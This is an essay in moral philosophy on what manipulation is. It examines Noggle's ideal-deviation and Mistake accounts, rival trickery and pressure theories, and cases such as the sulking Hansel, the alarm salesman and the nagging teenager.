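Noggle's second ideal for emotions is that they make things salient, or stand out in a person's attention, in proportion to how relevant those things are. He takes the idea of salience from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who held that emotions affect which information people take into account, which inferences they draw and which options they consider. For example, fear of an approaching tornado makes it hard to think about anything else, which is useful if the tornado is real.

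Noggle explains sulking with the example of Hansel and Gretel, who take turns choosing where to go for dinner. It is Gretel's turn, and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese and sulks. She already knows what he would like to eat. He sulks to make her feel sorry for him, so that she gives his preference more weight than she should when it is her turn to choose. The lever is emotion, and the ideal is that a consideration should be salient in proportion to its relevance. The deviation is the extra weight Gretel gives to Hansel's wishes.

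This diagnosis depends on whose turn it is. If it had been Hansel's turn and Gretel had forgotten, his sulk might only have restored his preference to its proper weight. It would have been childish, but by this standard not manipulative. The diagnosis also depends on why Gretel gives in. If she does so only because dinner with a sulking man is unpleasant, without feeling sorry for him or overrating his wishes, his sulk works as pressure, which Noggle's later Mistake Account explains through akrasia.

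Another of Noggle's examples shows that an emotion can be fitting and still distort attention. Jill is worried that her employer is about to lay people off. While she and her partner, Jack, are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, Jack brings up her job to make her anxious and easier to bully into visiting his. Her anxiety is reasonable and the risk may be real, but it has nothing to do with the holidays and draws her attention away from that decision.

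### The direction of the influence

Cohen names more than twenty things that "manipulation" can refer to, including conditioning, flattery, leading questions and guilt trips, and says that there are others. Noggle thinks that no list of techniques, however long, can define manipulation, because the same technique can be manipulation in one case and honest counsel in another. On his account, an influencer acts manipulatively when he tries to move his target away from, rather than toward, what he takes to be ideal for her.

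Suppose you describe starving children in Rwanda to a friend, in vivid detail, because you want him to feel sad enough to give their suffering the weight you think it morally deserves. You have influenced him by non-rational means, but Noggle thinks you surely have not manipulated him. Hansel also uses sympathy to change how much weight another person gives to something, but he wants his preference to get more weight than it should.

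Conditioning can also move desires toward or away from their ideal. Skinner's students tried to give him a desire that he had no reason to have. A behaviour therapist may use similar methods to give a patient desires that match what she already believes she has reason to do. A person who knows that flying is safe and badly wants to visit her grandchildren may need this kind of help to get on a plane. Noggle calls such influence "non-rational counselling". He draws the same contrast between distracting someone with red herrings and reminding her of important facts.

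The direction test also distinguishes manipulative appeals to emotion from other emotional appeals, which the bypass account failed to do. The health ministry wants smokers to be as afraid as they should be, whereas the officials in the security law example want the public to be more afraid than it should be, or afraid of the wrong thing. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) gives Churchill's wartime speeches and campaigns against texting while driving as further examples of emotional appeals that it would be implausible to call manipulative.

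An influencer can also bring one mental state closer to its ideal by moving another further from its own. For example, an aunt might invent a cousin's death from lung cancer to make her nephew as afraid of cigarettes as he ought to be. His fear would then fit the danger, but she would have produced it by giving him a false belief. Noggle discusses the general form of such cases, in which someone puts a person into a non-ideal state as a step toward an ideal one. He treats them as manipulation, and says that whether they are permissible depends partly on how important the final state is and how far the intermediate one falls short of the ideal.

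An influence can pass the direction test and still be unacceptable. Someone who sincerely offers good advice can be pushy or cruel, or refuse to take no for an answer. Noggle regards these as faults, but not as manipulation.

The test makes manipulation hard to detect. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To know whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have. A list of techniques would be much easier to apply, since anyone can check whether an advertisement contains a leading question. Noggle accepts this difficulty and suggests that it may help explain why the law prohibits few kinds of manipulation apart from fraud, perjury and similar deceptions. He concludes that morality should mainly encourage people to examine their own intentions. We are most likely to know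 the intentions of friends and family, but blame and punishment are often the wrong way to deal with them.

### Earlier accounts of trickery

The political theorist Robert Goodin treated manipulation as a kind of trickery before Noggle did. In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), he defined it as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what they would have decided without the interference.

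*Summer Reading*, Robert Wechsler's review of the book for City Ethics, describes the tactics Goodin catalogued, including lying, secrecy, propaganda, information overload, and various tricks of language and rhetoric. Most of these violate an ideal for belief. For instance, secrecy keeps relevant facts from people, and overload makes it hard to attend to them. But Goodin left out tactics that play on people's psychological weaknesses, so his theory covers desire and emotion much less.

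Wechsler also has a good objection to the second part of the test. If officials make a deal in secret, the public may have no will about it that the officials could oppose. The ideal-deviation account avoids this difficulty because it does not require manipulators to change anyone's decision. Someone who lies to strengthen a friend's resolution acts manipulatively, even if the friend would have kept it anyway.

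The first part of the test is too narrow if some manipulation involves no deception. Noggle's example is the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite it as a classic piece of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it difficult to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. The example is debatable because insinuations can deceive, as Iago's do. Nagging and peer pressure are clearer counterexamples to Goodin. On Noggle's own account, whether the advertisement was manipulative depends on whether its makers thought voters should be that frightened of Goldwater.

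Vance Kasten, also writing in 1980, came closer to the later view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that manipulation occurs when someone misleads a person into doing something different in kind from what she intends to do. Many of his examples involve deception, but in others the manipulator makes someone feel inappropriate guilt. So for Kasten, being misled does not always mean having a false belief. Unlike Noggle, who wrote later, he did not develop separate ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions.

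Noggle acknowledges his greatest debt to Claudia Mills's account. In a 1995 paper on political manipulation, she wrote that a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. The manipulator chooses reasons for their power to influence the other person, without caring whether they justify anything, and a bad reason may work better than a good one. A politician fits this description if he knows that his rival's economic plan would do modest harm but tells voters that it would ruin the country.

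The two accounts agree that whether an influence is manipulative depends on the manipulator's own view of what is good or bad, and they classify the manipulation of beliefs in nearly the same way. Noggle's account adds the manipulation of desires and emotions. Satan tries to get Christ to eat, and Skinner's students try to get Skinner to move, without using arguments to persuade them. Noggle remarks that such cases are frustrating partly because the manipulator has stopped giving reasons altogether.

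The gap between the two accounts may be smaller than this suggests. Noggle wrote in 2021 that getting someone to act on a false belief, an excessive emotion or an irrational desire amounts to getting her to act on a bad reason. If hunger is a bad reason for Christ to break his fast, then Satan is giving him a bad reason, but not disguising it. Christ could give in while knowing that he had better reason to go on fasting, whereas Mills's definition requires the target to mistake the bad reason for a good one. Temptation is therefore still a counterexample to her account, at least as she stated it.

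Dunstan describes another case. Bill learns that he and his colleague Ben are candidates for a promotion. He gives Ben several good reasons to resign, such as his long commute and the poor management, but doesn't mention the promotion. Ben resigns and Bill gets the job. Bill's reasons were all good, but he still seems to have manipulated Ben. Mills cannot easily explain this by saying that Bill should have told Ben everything, because she thinks people who argue for something usually have no duty to present the other side.

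The ideal for attention easily explains the case, since Bill tried to stop Ben from considering a fact that he knew was relevant. But this ideal may cover too much. A job applicant who does not mention that she is often late also keeps a relevant fact from someone, and few people would call her manipulative. A defender could reply that employers expect applicants to present themselves favourably and can ask about punctuality, whereas Ben had no reason to suspect that Bill was hiding anything. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what people may expect of one another, which is not part of the ideals for belief.

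### Why it is wrong to lead someone astray

Noggle wanted his definition to explain why manipulation is wrong even when it involves no deception. One common explanation of why lying is wrong is that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises to say only what he believes. Noggle doubts that people have a similar general agreement not to manipulate each other. People need a practice of truthfulness to communicate, but they could have a social life without a rule against sulking. It would also be very hard to tell when someone had broken such an agreement, for the same reasons that it is hard to know what Smith was trying to do to Jones. Noggle does think that close friends implicitly agree not to manipulate each other. That helps explain why Hansel has wronged Gretel, but it does not explain what is wrong with manipulating a stranger.

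His general explanation is that the ideals are worth living up to, and that people have them as goals simply because they are rational and moral agents. Anyone who reasons is trying to have true beliefs and to think about the relevant ones, and anyone who deliberates is trying to act on the conclusion. Emotions belong more to moral agency, since they attach people to each other and to their projects, and without them we would be cold calculators. A manipulator tries to defeat these goals, and so fails to respect the other person as a rational and moral agent and treats her as less than a person. This is why a failed attempt is still an affront, and why someone can complain of manipulation that did her no harm.

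Noggle admits that this explanation is simple, but he thinks its simplicity counts in its favour. People already associate manipulation with treating someone as a machine, so a correct definition should make it easy to see what is wrong with manipulation. In his view, degrading someone always counts against an action, but manipulation is not always wrong on balance. There are worse things, and an interrogator may have good enough reason to frighten a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is.

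But the explanation implies that something is wrong with every case that meets the definition, and some of these cases seem entirely innocent. Greenspan gives the example of cheering up a friend whose life has lately been depressing by drawing attention to the good things in it. If the friend's sadness is fitting, and his troubles matter most at the moment, then distracting him moves his emotions away from their ideal, but it would be strange to call this degrading. Noggle could reply that melancholy itself distorts attention, so most attempts to cheer people up move them toward the ideal. This is often true, but after a bereavement a friend's sadness may be exactly as great as it should be, and it can still be kind to take him to a silly film.

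Anne Barnhill's version of the definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, could help with this case. It adds that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or probably not in the circumstances. An evening's distraction probably does the bereaved friend good, so it need not be manipulation. Greenspan instead calls it manipulation but denies that it is objectionable. She thinks the usual fault in manipulation is that it sets unfair terms for dealing with other people, because the manipulator takes more than a fair share of control over someone else's choice. We allow our friends some of this control when we count on them to cheer us up. Her account explains the innocent case better than an appeal to ideals does. It is less helpful with Iago, whose offence seems to include what he does to Othello's mind as well as the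 control he gains over it.

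## Whose standards decide whether an influence leads someone astray?

A door-to-door salesman of burglar alarms wants a homeowner, Ruth, to be very frightened, so he describes in detail what burglars can do to a home. He says nothing false. On the ideal-deviation account, he acts manipulatively if he is trying to make her more frightened than she ideally would be. But he, Ruth and a criminologist might all disagree about how much fear is ideal.

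Noggle recognized in 1996 that nobody has a procedure for working out which facts are relevant to a decision, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He considered three standards for setting the ideal. The objective standard is how frightened Ruth should really be, given the danger. The target-relative standard is how frightened she thinks she should be, and the influencer-relative standard is how frightened the salesman thinks she should be. Noggle chose the influencer-relative standard.

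Suppose Ruth thinks burglary isn't worth worrying about. The table shows how the verdict on the salesman changes with what he believes and with the real risk. A risk is "high" if it would justify the fear he is trying to cause.

| How frightened the salesman thinks Ruth should be | Real risk | Objective standard | Target-relative standard | Influencer-relative standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very | High | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
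| Very | Low | Manipulative | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Hardly at all | High | Not manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |
| Hardly at all | Low | Manipulative | Manipulative | Manipulative |

The target-relative standard is the easiest to reject. Dunstan points out that under this standard, you manipulate someone whenever you try to convince her of something she currently thinks is false, even if you do it honestly. A salesman with good evidence of a wave of burglaries would be manipulating Ruth just by disagreeing with her. One could reply that Ruth surely thinks her fear should match the actual danger, but then we have to find out what the danger is, which means using the objective standard.

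The target's own view still matters for desires, since the ideal for desires is that they agree with her judgment. A tempter must therefore have some idea of what that judgment is, not just a view about what would be best for her.

The objective and influencer-relative standards give different results for two of the salesmen. One sincerely but wrongly believes that Ruth is in danger, and the other is a cynic who wrongly thinks she is perfectly safe.

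### The parallel with lying

Noggle's first argument for the influencer-relative standard is that it makes manipulation work like lying. If I tell you that the bank is closed, believing that it is open, I have lied even if the bank closed early that day. On an objective standard for manipulation, I would not be acting manipulatively if I told you a sneaky lie to get you to do something and the lie happened to be true. I could also act manipulatively by telling you something that I sincerely believed was true and relevant. Noggle finds both results counterintuitive. He adds that if the influencer's view sets the standard for beliefs, symmetry suggests that it should also do so for desires and emotions.

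The case of the cynical salesman supports this argument. He set out to frighten a woman he believed to be safe, and it would be strange if his conduct were any better because, unknown to him, there were burglars in the next street.

But even if acting manipulatively is like lying, being manipulated may be like being deceived, in that it depends partly on the facts. A lie that turns out to be true doesn't deceive anyone. Noggle recognizes this distinction but says that acting manipulatively should be the basic notion. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to judge influencers, but less obviously right for someone who wants to know what has happened to Ruth.

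Noggle's second argument is that people should be able to tell when they are acting manipulatively. An influencer may not know what is really appropriate for someone else, or what that person thinks is appropriate. He can be sure only of what he himself thinks is appropriate. On either of the other standards, people would often manipulate without knowing it, and Noggle thinks it makes little sense to prohibit something that people can't tell they are doing.

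This argument is weaker. We have speed limits even though drivers can break them without knowing it. Noggle could reply that drivers can check a speedometer, whereas nobody has an instrument for measuring appropriate fear. But the salesman could look up the local crime figures, and we might reasonably expect him to do so before he uses fear to make a sale. The argument also assumes that people know their own intentions, which Dunstan doubts.

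### The sincere racist and the sincere advertiser

The salesman who is sincere but wrong is more difficult for Noggle, who discusses two similar cases. In the first, a sincere racist tries to stir up racial fear because he thinks his listeners ought to be afraid. On Noggle's view he isn't acting manipulatively, because he is trying to move them toward what he takes to be their ideal state. The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested the second case to Noggle as a counterexample, in which a sincere advertiser uses non-rational persuasion. Noggle accepts that this advertiser doesn't act manipulatively either, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, but he wonders whether any such advertisers exist.

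He extends the point to sulking. Many children and some adults believe that their troubles matter more than other people's. When they sulk to get attention, they are asking for what they think they are owed, so they aren't acting manipulatively.

Noggle acknowledges that some people find these verdicts counterintuitive. A politician who privately thinks the fear is nonsense but wants votes could give the same speech as the racist, word for word. Both audiences would end up with the same unjustified fear, so if one can complain of manipulation, it is natural to think the other can too.

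Noggle replies that we can condemn the sincere racist for something other than manipulation, because some beliefs are so indefensible and harmful that just holding them can be highly immoral. He even says that the sincere racist might be worse than the politician who only pretends to be racist, because the racist really has these beliefs. The two faults also call for different responses, since refutation and education are appropriate for racism, but there would be no point in refuting the politician, who already agrees with us.

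This is a good answer to the worry that Noggle excuses the racist. It does little to help the racist's audience, who may want a word for what happened to them as well as for what is wrong with him.

The racist's sincerity also excuses only his attempt to make his listeners afraid, not every method he might use. If he invents a crime to frighten them, he acts manipulatively even by his own standard, like the aunt who invented a cousin's death.

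### Hanna's cult leader

Hanna (2015), in *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences*, uses a case of this kind to argue for an objective standard. A cult leader recruits people by the usual methods of cults, short of coercion. He sincerely believes that these methods help recruits see the truth and decide sensibly whether to join. So he is directing them toward standards he considers ideal, but Hanna doesn't think this rules out manipulation.

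Dunstan defends the influencer-relative standard by looking more closely at the methods, such as love bombing, in which members shower a newcomer with affection until he commits himself. The leader knows the affection is exaggerated, so he knows he is giving recruits a false belief, even if he thinks it will lead them to the truth. That makes him a manipulator by his own standard.

This works for love bombing, but not for methods that involve no pretence. Suppose the leader keeps recruits awake for two nights because he honestly believes that exhaustion clears the mind. Dunstan holds that some techniques, such as conditioning, are unavoidably manipulative. But Noggle argued that no technique is manipulative in itself, and Dunstan elsewhere accepts that a psychologist can use conditioning to help an anxious patient. If the cult leader sincerely thinks he is doing the same sort of thing, he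 still seems not to count as manipulative under the influencer-relative standard. I suspect most people will find this harder to accept than the verdict on the advertiser.

Dunstan has a separate objection to objective standards. Scholars once taught that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids, called humours. They were wrong, so on an objective standard they were manipulating their apprentices. And since religions contradict each other, at least some sincere preachers must be manipulating their congregations. These results would be absurd, but they don't follow from Hanna's view. He thinks manipulators use non-rational means, and a teacher who explains the humours with the best arguments of his day isn't using such means.

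The cynical salesman is a bigger problem for Hanna. The salesman uses non-rational means, but Ruth's fear turns out to fit the danger. Hanna could look for a fault elsewhere, perhaps in Ruth's basing her fear on a vivid story and not on evidence. Otherwise he has to say that the salesman was lucky and didn't manipulate her.

If the standard is objective, there must also be a fact about which emotions are appropriate. Klenk notes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that how serious this problem is depends on one's views in metaethics, the study of what moral and similar standards are. The problem is also more serious in some cases than in others. We can learn a good deal from crime figures about how afraid of burglars Ruth should be, but there are no figures for how guilty a daughter should feel about worrying her parents.

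According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill thinks that our use of the word "manipulation" is inconsistent on whether the standard is objective or the influencer's own. This seems right, and it might explain why the argument has gone on for so long. People ask what the salesman was trying to do, but when they think about Ruth, they ask whether her fear makes sense. If he was sincere but wrong, they may want to say both that he didn't act manipulatively and that she was manipulated. We could allow both by judging the act by his standard and the result by an objective one. Ruth would then have been manipulated by someone who wasn't being manipulative, which sounds odd, though perhaps no odder than being misled by someone who wasn't lying.

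### Which of the influencer's beliefs count?

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, credits Noggle's account with being simple and fairly clear, and with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality. But he finds its influencer-relative standard ambiguous. The standard is what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target, and Werner points out that it is unclear how far this view has to come from trying to identify with the target or take on her role.

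Mike's guilt trip kept his daughter Janice from visiting New York. He may well believe that a daughter should feel terrible about frightening her parents. If that belief sets the standard, he was moving Janice toward the ideal and didn't manipulate her, although his behaviour looked like a clear case of manipulation. But Mike may never have asked himself how much his own anxiety should count when Janice decides where to travel. In that case, his belief is hardly a view about what is ideal for Janice.

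Werner argues that the validity of the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal state must matter in an influencer-centred account. He proposes adding an identification requirement, under which the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target counts only if it is suitably grounded in an effort to see things from the target's position.

This would handle Mike's case well, along with those of adults who sulk because they think their own troubles matter most. It might also cover a sincere alarm salesman who has never wondered whether Ruth would rather sleep soundly. It would help less with the sincere racist, who may easily identify with listeners of his own race. It would also weaken Noggle's argument that people should be able to tell when they are acting manipulatively. Mike knows what he believes about daughters, but he may not know whether he has tried hard enough to see things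 as Janice does.

Dunstan illustrates a related problem with a man he calls Casanova, who thinks people should ideally believe whatever will attract the person they are pursuing. If a friend falls for someone devout, Casanova will talk the friend into that person's religion, even if Casanova thinks it is false. By his own standard, he is improving his friend's beliefs. Dunstan replies that influencers don't get to choose the ideals. Beliefs should be true, whatever Casanova thinks, and Casanova's view matters only to the question of which beliefs are true.

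The parallel with lying supports Dunstan here. A doctor who tells a dying patient that she will recover is still lying to her, even if he thinks she would be better off believing it. So when we ask what an influencer thinks is ideal for the target, we should be asking what he thinks is true, relevant or fitting, not whether he thinks the influence would do her good.

An influencer may think that an emotion is fitting for one person and not for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the political theorist Keith Dowding's ideal conditions for democratic persuasion as ruling out appeals to emotions that the persuader doesn't share. Taken literally, this would stop a health minister who has never smoked from frightening smokers about their lungs, since he has no such fear for himself. Noggle's version is more sensible, because the minister only has to think that the fear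 is fitting for smokers.

### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Some people want the definition to include the target's good. In one of Barnhill's examples, which Dunstan quotes, an adviser believes it would be best for the president to win re-election, but worries that he isn't motivated enough. He went to Yale and feels malice toward people who went to Princeton, so she reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill doesn't think this is manipulation.

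Dunstan agrees that it need not be, but only because the adviser might find the rivalry childish and still think it appropriate for the president. By that standard, influencers could excuse themselves too easily, since a swindler with a low opinion of his victims could say that panic is appropriate for people like them.

Barnhill's own explanation appeals to the president's interests. Her definition counts a shortfall from the ideals only if it typically works against the target's interests or is likely to do so on this occasion. Unlike Noggle's definition, which concerns what the influencer attempts, hers concerns the effect on the target. It also requires the influence to be direct. Gerald Harrison explains in his 2015 review of the collection in which the definition appeared that this means saying or doing something to the target. Barnhill excludes cases in which someone changes the target's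 circumstances and the target responds to them ideally, as the psychiatrist did when she followed her hospital's rules.

Harrison also applies the clause to malice. Intense malice that a person can't fully control is typically bad for her, so appealing to it is manipulative. Cold, well-controlled malice typically isn't bad for her, so appealing to it is manipulative only when acting on it would be against her interests. The verdict on the president should therefore depend on how well he controls his feelings about Princeton.

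One worry is that the clause rules out well-meant manipulation. According to Klenk, Barnhill holds that manipulation must hurt the target's self-interest. Dunstan objects to her view with a second version of the re-election case, in which the opponent didn't go to Princeton but the adviser says he did. The lie serves the president as well as the truth did, and Dunstan thinks it is still plainly manipulative.

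But Barnhill can agree with him, because her account includes the word "typically". False beliefs are usually bad for the people who hold them, so it doesn't matter that this one is useful. According to Harrison's review, she makes room for well-meant manipulation in much the same way. For example, a nurse might flirt with a patient to get him to take his medicine. It is in his interest to take it, but not to be the sort of person who takes it only when someone flirts with him.

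The clause now excludes very little, because almost any failure to meet the ideals is typically bad for people under some description. When the bereaved friend's companions drag him to a silly film, he forgets his grief for an evening, which is often good for people, but he is also easily distracted from what matters, which is typically bad for them. His companions are manipulating him under the second description but not the first, and the definition gives no rule for choosing between the two descriptions.

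We could drop "typically" and count only influences that are likely to harm the target on the particular occasion. Well-meant manipulation would then be impossible. A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem with this. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well be right to do it, but some other way of helping her would have been better. If the benefit to Tonya means that Irving didn't manipulate her, it is hard to explain why.

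So it seems better to leave the target's interests out of the definition and consider them when we ask how bad the manipulation was. Suppose the risk of burglary is low and the salesman knows it, but the alarm he sells Ruth includes a smoke detector that later saves her life. She is better off for having met him, but he still tried to make her much more frightened of burglars than he thought she had reason to be.

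## Is pressure a separate kind of manipulation from trickery?

The alarm salesman could also make his sale without frightening Ruth. He could sit in her kitchen and keep asking her to sign until, at ten at night, she signs to get him out of the house. She believes nothing false about burglars or alarms, and she knows what he is doing. He hasn't made her any more afraid, so it doesn't matter whose standard we use to judge her fear. Many people would still say that he manipulated her.

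Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail can all work like this. A teenager nags for a phone, and his father buys one to get some peace. A boy's friends let him know that they will think less of him if he won't smoke, and he is right to believe them. Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship if she does Y, and he means it. These tactics resemble Iago's tricks in that the influencer gets his way without trying to show the target that his proposal is a good idea.

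A trickery account can explain some of these cases. Friends who warn a boy that everyone will laugh at him are usually exaggerating, and emotional blackmail often comes with a guilt trip that makes the target feel guiltier than she should. But the tactics still look manipulative without the exaggeration and the guilt. Defenders of trickery accounts must then deny that these tactics are manipulation, accept pressure as a second kind of manipulation, or find some less obvious fault in Ruth's decision to sign.

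### Pressure short of coercion

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest pressure accounts in their 1986 book on informed consent. In their main example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one doctor persuades a patient to take a necessary drug, another coerces him, and a third makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. In the third case, the patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants a good relationship with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

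Joel Feinberg placed manipulation on a "spectrum of force" that runs from physical compulsion, through coercion, down to enticement and simple requests. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver tried to say where manipulation begins and ends on such a scale. In their view, it begins when the influencer stops mainly trying to convince the target, in good faith, that the action fits the target's own assessment of the outcomes, and instead tries to engineer agreement by pressing on whatever features of the target's motivation he thinks he can exploit. Manipulation becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

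This describes Ruth's salesman well. He stopped trying to convince her at about seven o'clock, and a rational person could still have told him to leave.

The pressure account fails as a theory of all manipulation, because Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Cohen gives a more ordinary example. You ask me whether Nicky is at home, and I answer that she isn't home on Wednesdays. That is true, but today isn't Wednesday, and I know you think it is. I have fooled you without pressuring you. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure, so the account is better read as offering a sufficient condition for manipulation.

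Even then, the account covers too much. A shop that offers ten per cent off until Friday makes it more expensive to say no, and so does a union that threatens to strike. On most views neither is coercing anyone, but it would be odd to call every discount and every strike threat manipulation. Kligman and Culver can appeal to the influencer's aim, since a shop may honestly think that its customers will benefit from the offer. But a union can threaten to strike without thinking that a pay rise is in the employer's interest, because the threat works by making a pay rise cheaper than a strike.

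Cohen also argues that the amount of pressure doesn't determine whether an act is manipulation or coercion. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who likes toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the offer much harder to resist than the threat, yet people usually regard the threat as coercive and the offer as manipulative. Some readers will doubt that the offer is manipulative, since it is simply a very good price for shoes. Cohen's other example is better: a teenager may be able to ignore the risk of arrest for breaking the law, but not a girl he has a crush on who says she'll think he's really cool if he does it.

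Even if a single scale existed, we would have to decide where on it manipulation ends. Cohen mentions two proposals, the point at which the pressure becomes irresistible and the point at which the influencer becomes more responsible for the choice than the target is. We have no reason to expect these points to coincide. The speaker's words may not settle the question either. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you" could be a fair warning, manipulation or a threat, depending on the couple and how they understand each other.

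### Trickery or pressure

Neither trickery nor pressure covers every case of manipulation, so the obvious solution is to allow both, as Rudinow did in 1978. He first proposed that people attempt to manipulate someone when they try to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness he thinks will leave the target unable to resist. His final definition therefore mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness, which includes manipulative pressure.

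This improves on the pure pressure account. The shop with the discount need not be aiming at anyone's weakness, but a salesman who has noticed that Ruth can't bear to be rude to a guest is aiming at hers. Several later philosophers, including Shlomo Sher, have also defined manipulation disjunctively, as one thing or another.

The disjunctive view doesn't explain why we use one word for both trickery and pressure. Noggle thinks that this "cries out for explanation", and that we should accept two unrelated kinds of manipulation only after a serious attempt to find something they share. That seems reasonable, but the disjunctive view wouldn't be silly if the attempt failed. "Jade" turned out to name two different minerals that look alike and that people carve for the same purposes. Being tricked and being worn down might likewise have little in common except how it feels to discover afterwards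 that someone has manipulated you.

Greenspan suggests that pressure and trickery belong together because manipulation is partly deception and partly coercion, without being a clear case of either. She explains the case of the professor whose students conditioned him to leave his corner in this way. Plenty of real manipulation is mixed like this. If Irving tells Tonya that her friends will be twice as angry as they really will be, he adds a false belief to real pressure.

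But a theory that requires both elements excludes cases that involve only one, such as the pickpocket's partner who deceives a victim by pointing at a balloon, or the friends who pressure the boy who won't smoke. Sapir Handelman's looser version places manipulation in a space bounded by rational persuasion, lying and coercion, with a further dimension for how much control the influencer has. Cohen objects that Handelman doesn't specify which mixtures are manipulation, or explain how persuasion, which provides information, could mix with deception, which conceals it. The second objection is less serious, since a salesman can tell a customer three truths and a lie. The first is a real problem, because most conversations with a salesman fall somewhere in that space.

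Marcia Baron looked for the common element in the manipulator's character. In a 2003 paper, she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, that of trying to influence other people too much, in the wrong ways or for the wrong ends. The opposite vice is refusing to interfere at all, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. The salesman who terrifies Ruth and the one who won't leave her kitchen both have the vice of excess. But so do a robber and a man who keeps giving his sister excellent arguments for changing careers after she has asked him to stop. The robber is coercing people and the brother is a nuisance, but Baron's description doesn't distinguish either from a manipulator.

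### Giving in as a mistake

Noggle (2020), in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, proposed a different common element, that pressure and trickery both induce a mistake. He argued that manipulative pressure works only if the target makes the mistake of acting akratically, against her own judgment.

Cohen sets out the reasoning behind this. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to do X and she would rather not. He could offer her so much that X becomes her best option, as an employer does when he doubles someone's salary. Or he could penalize refusal so heavily that X becomes the least bad option left, as a robber does. In either case it is rational for her to do X. If the offer or penalty is too small for that, she still has most reason to refuse, and if she gives in anyway, she has chosen the lesser good. For Noggle, manipulative pressure consists of incentives and penalties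 too small to make compliance the right choice. It works because people sometimes overreact to them.

Ruth's decision to sign was faulty after all. She thought at nine o'clock that she would be better off without the alarm, and she still thought so when she signed at ten, so she failed to act on her own judgment. In his 2025 book, Noggle accordingly defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes, and calls this the Mistake Account. The word "processes" lets the definition cover Ruth's case, since she adopted no faulty belief.

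The 1996 theory already included akrasia, or weakness of will, in the case of Satan tempting Christ to break his fast. Satan made giving in more attractive, and the salesman achieves much the same effect by making refusal more unpleasant. The new claim is that all manipulative pressure works through akrasia.

The claim has clear advantages. It explains why the robber's victim isn't making a mistake, and so why robbery isn't manipulation. It explains why an ordinary discount isn't manipulative, since someone who wanted the coat anyway has good reason to buy it before Friday. It also makes Rudinow's remark about playing on a weakness more precise, because the weakness would be weakness of will.

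### A nagging teenager, with numbers

It may seem strange that a small annoyance could overcome a much better reason. A simple model shows how this might happen. Suppose that a person divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days he has to wait for it:

present value = value / (1 + delay in days)

Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. The father of the nagging teenager can give in and get immediate relief, which is worth 4 to him, or hold out for three days, until his son drops the subject. Holding out lets him keep his money and his authority, which is worth 10. When the nagging starts, relief is worth 4 / 1 = 4 and holding out is worth 10 / 4 = 2.5, so he gives in.

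Ten days earlier, he would have made the opposite choice. Relief was then ten days away and worth 4 / 11, or about 0.36. The benefit of holding out was thirteen days away and worth 10 / 14, or about 0.71. The table also includes a second teenager, who faces nagging so bad that relief from it is worth 12.

| When the father considers it | Giving in (relief worth 4) | Giving in (relief worth 12) | Holding out |
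|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the nagging | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.71 |
| One day before | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| When the nagging starts | 4 | 12 | 2.5 |

With the first teenager, the father's preference changes one day before the nagging begins. It changes because relief is closer, not because he has learned anything new about phones or his son. If he had discounted every day of delay by the same percentage, his preference would have stayed the same, because both values would have risen in proportion as time passed. The model also explains why a sensible father might announce well in advance that there will be no phone before Christmas, or leave the decision to someone who won't be in the house.

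The numbers measure how strongly he desires each option, not which one he judges best. If he buys the phone while thinking he shouldn't, he is akratic. But his judgment may change along with his desires. By Friday evening he may have talked himself into thinking a phone would be useful for emergencies. He would then be doing what he thinks best at the time, so he wouldn't be akratic in the strict sense.

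Noggle could still argue that the father's new opinion involves a mistake, because he gave too much weight to peace and quiet, much as Gretel gave too much weight to Hansel's wishes when he sulked about dinner. The nagging would then be manipulative because it led the father into a faulty mental state, which is how trickery is supposed to work. So this case is a weaker objection to the general claim that manipulation induces mistakes than to the specific claim that pressure always works through akrasia.

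### Does nagging use up willpower?

Michael Cholbi offered another explanation of why people give in, based on ego depletion. This is the idea that self-control uses a limited resource, so resisting one thing leaves a person less able to resist the next. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, a manipulator can wear down a target's resistance to temptation until she forms an intention that doesn't reflect her considered values. This would explain why the tenth request works when the first nine failed. It also suggests that a trickery account could include faulty intentions among the faulty mental states it lists.

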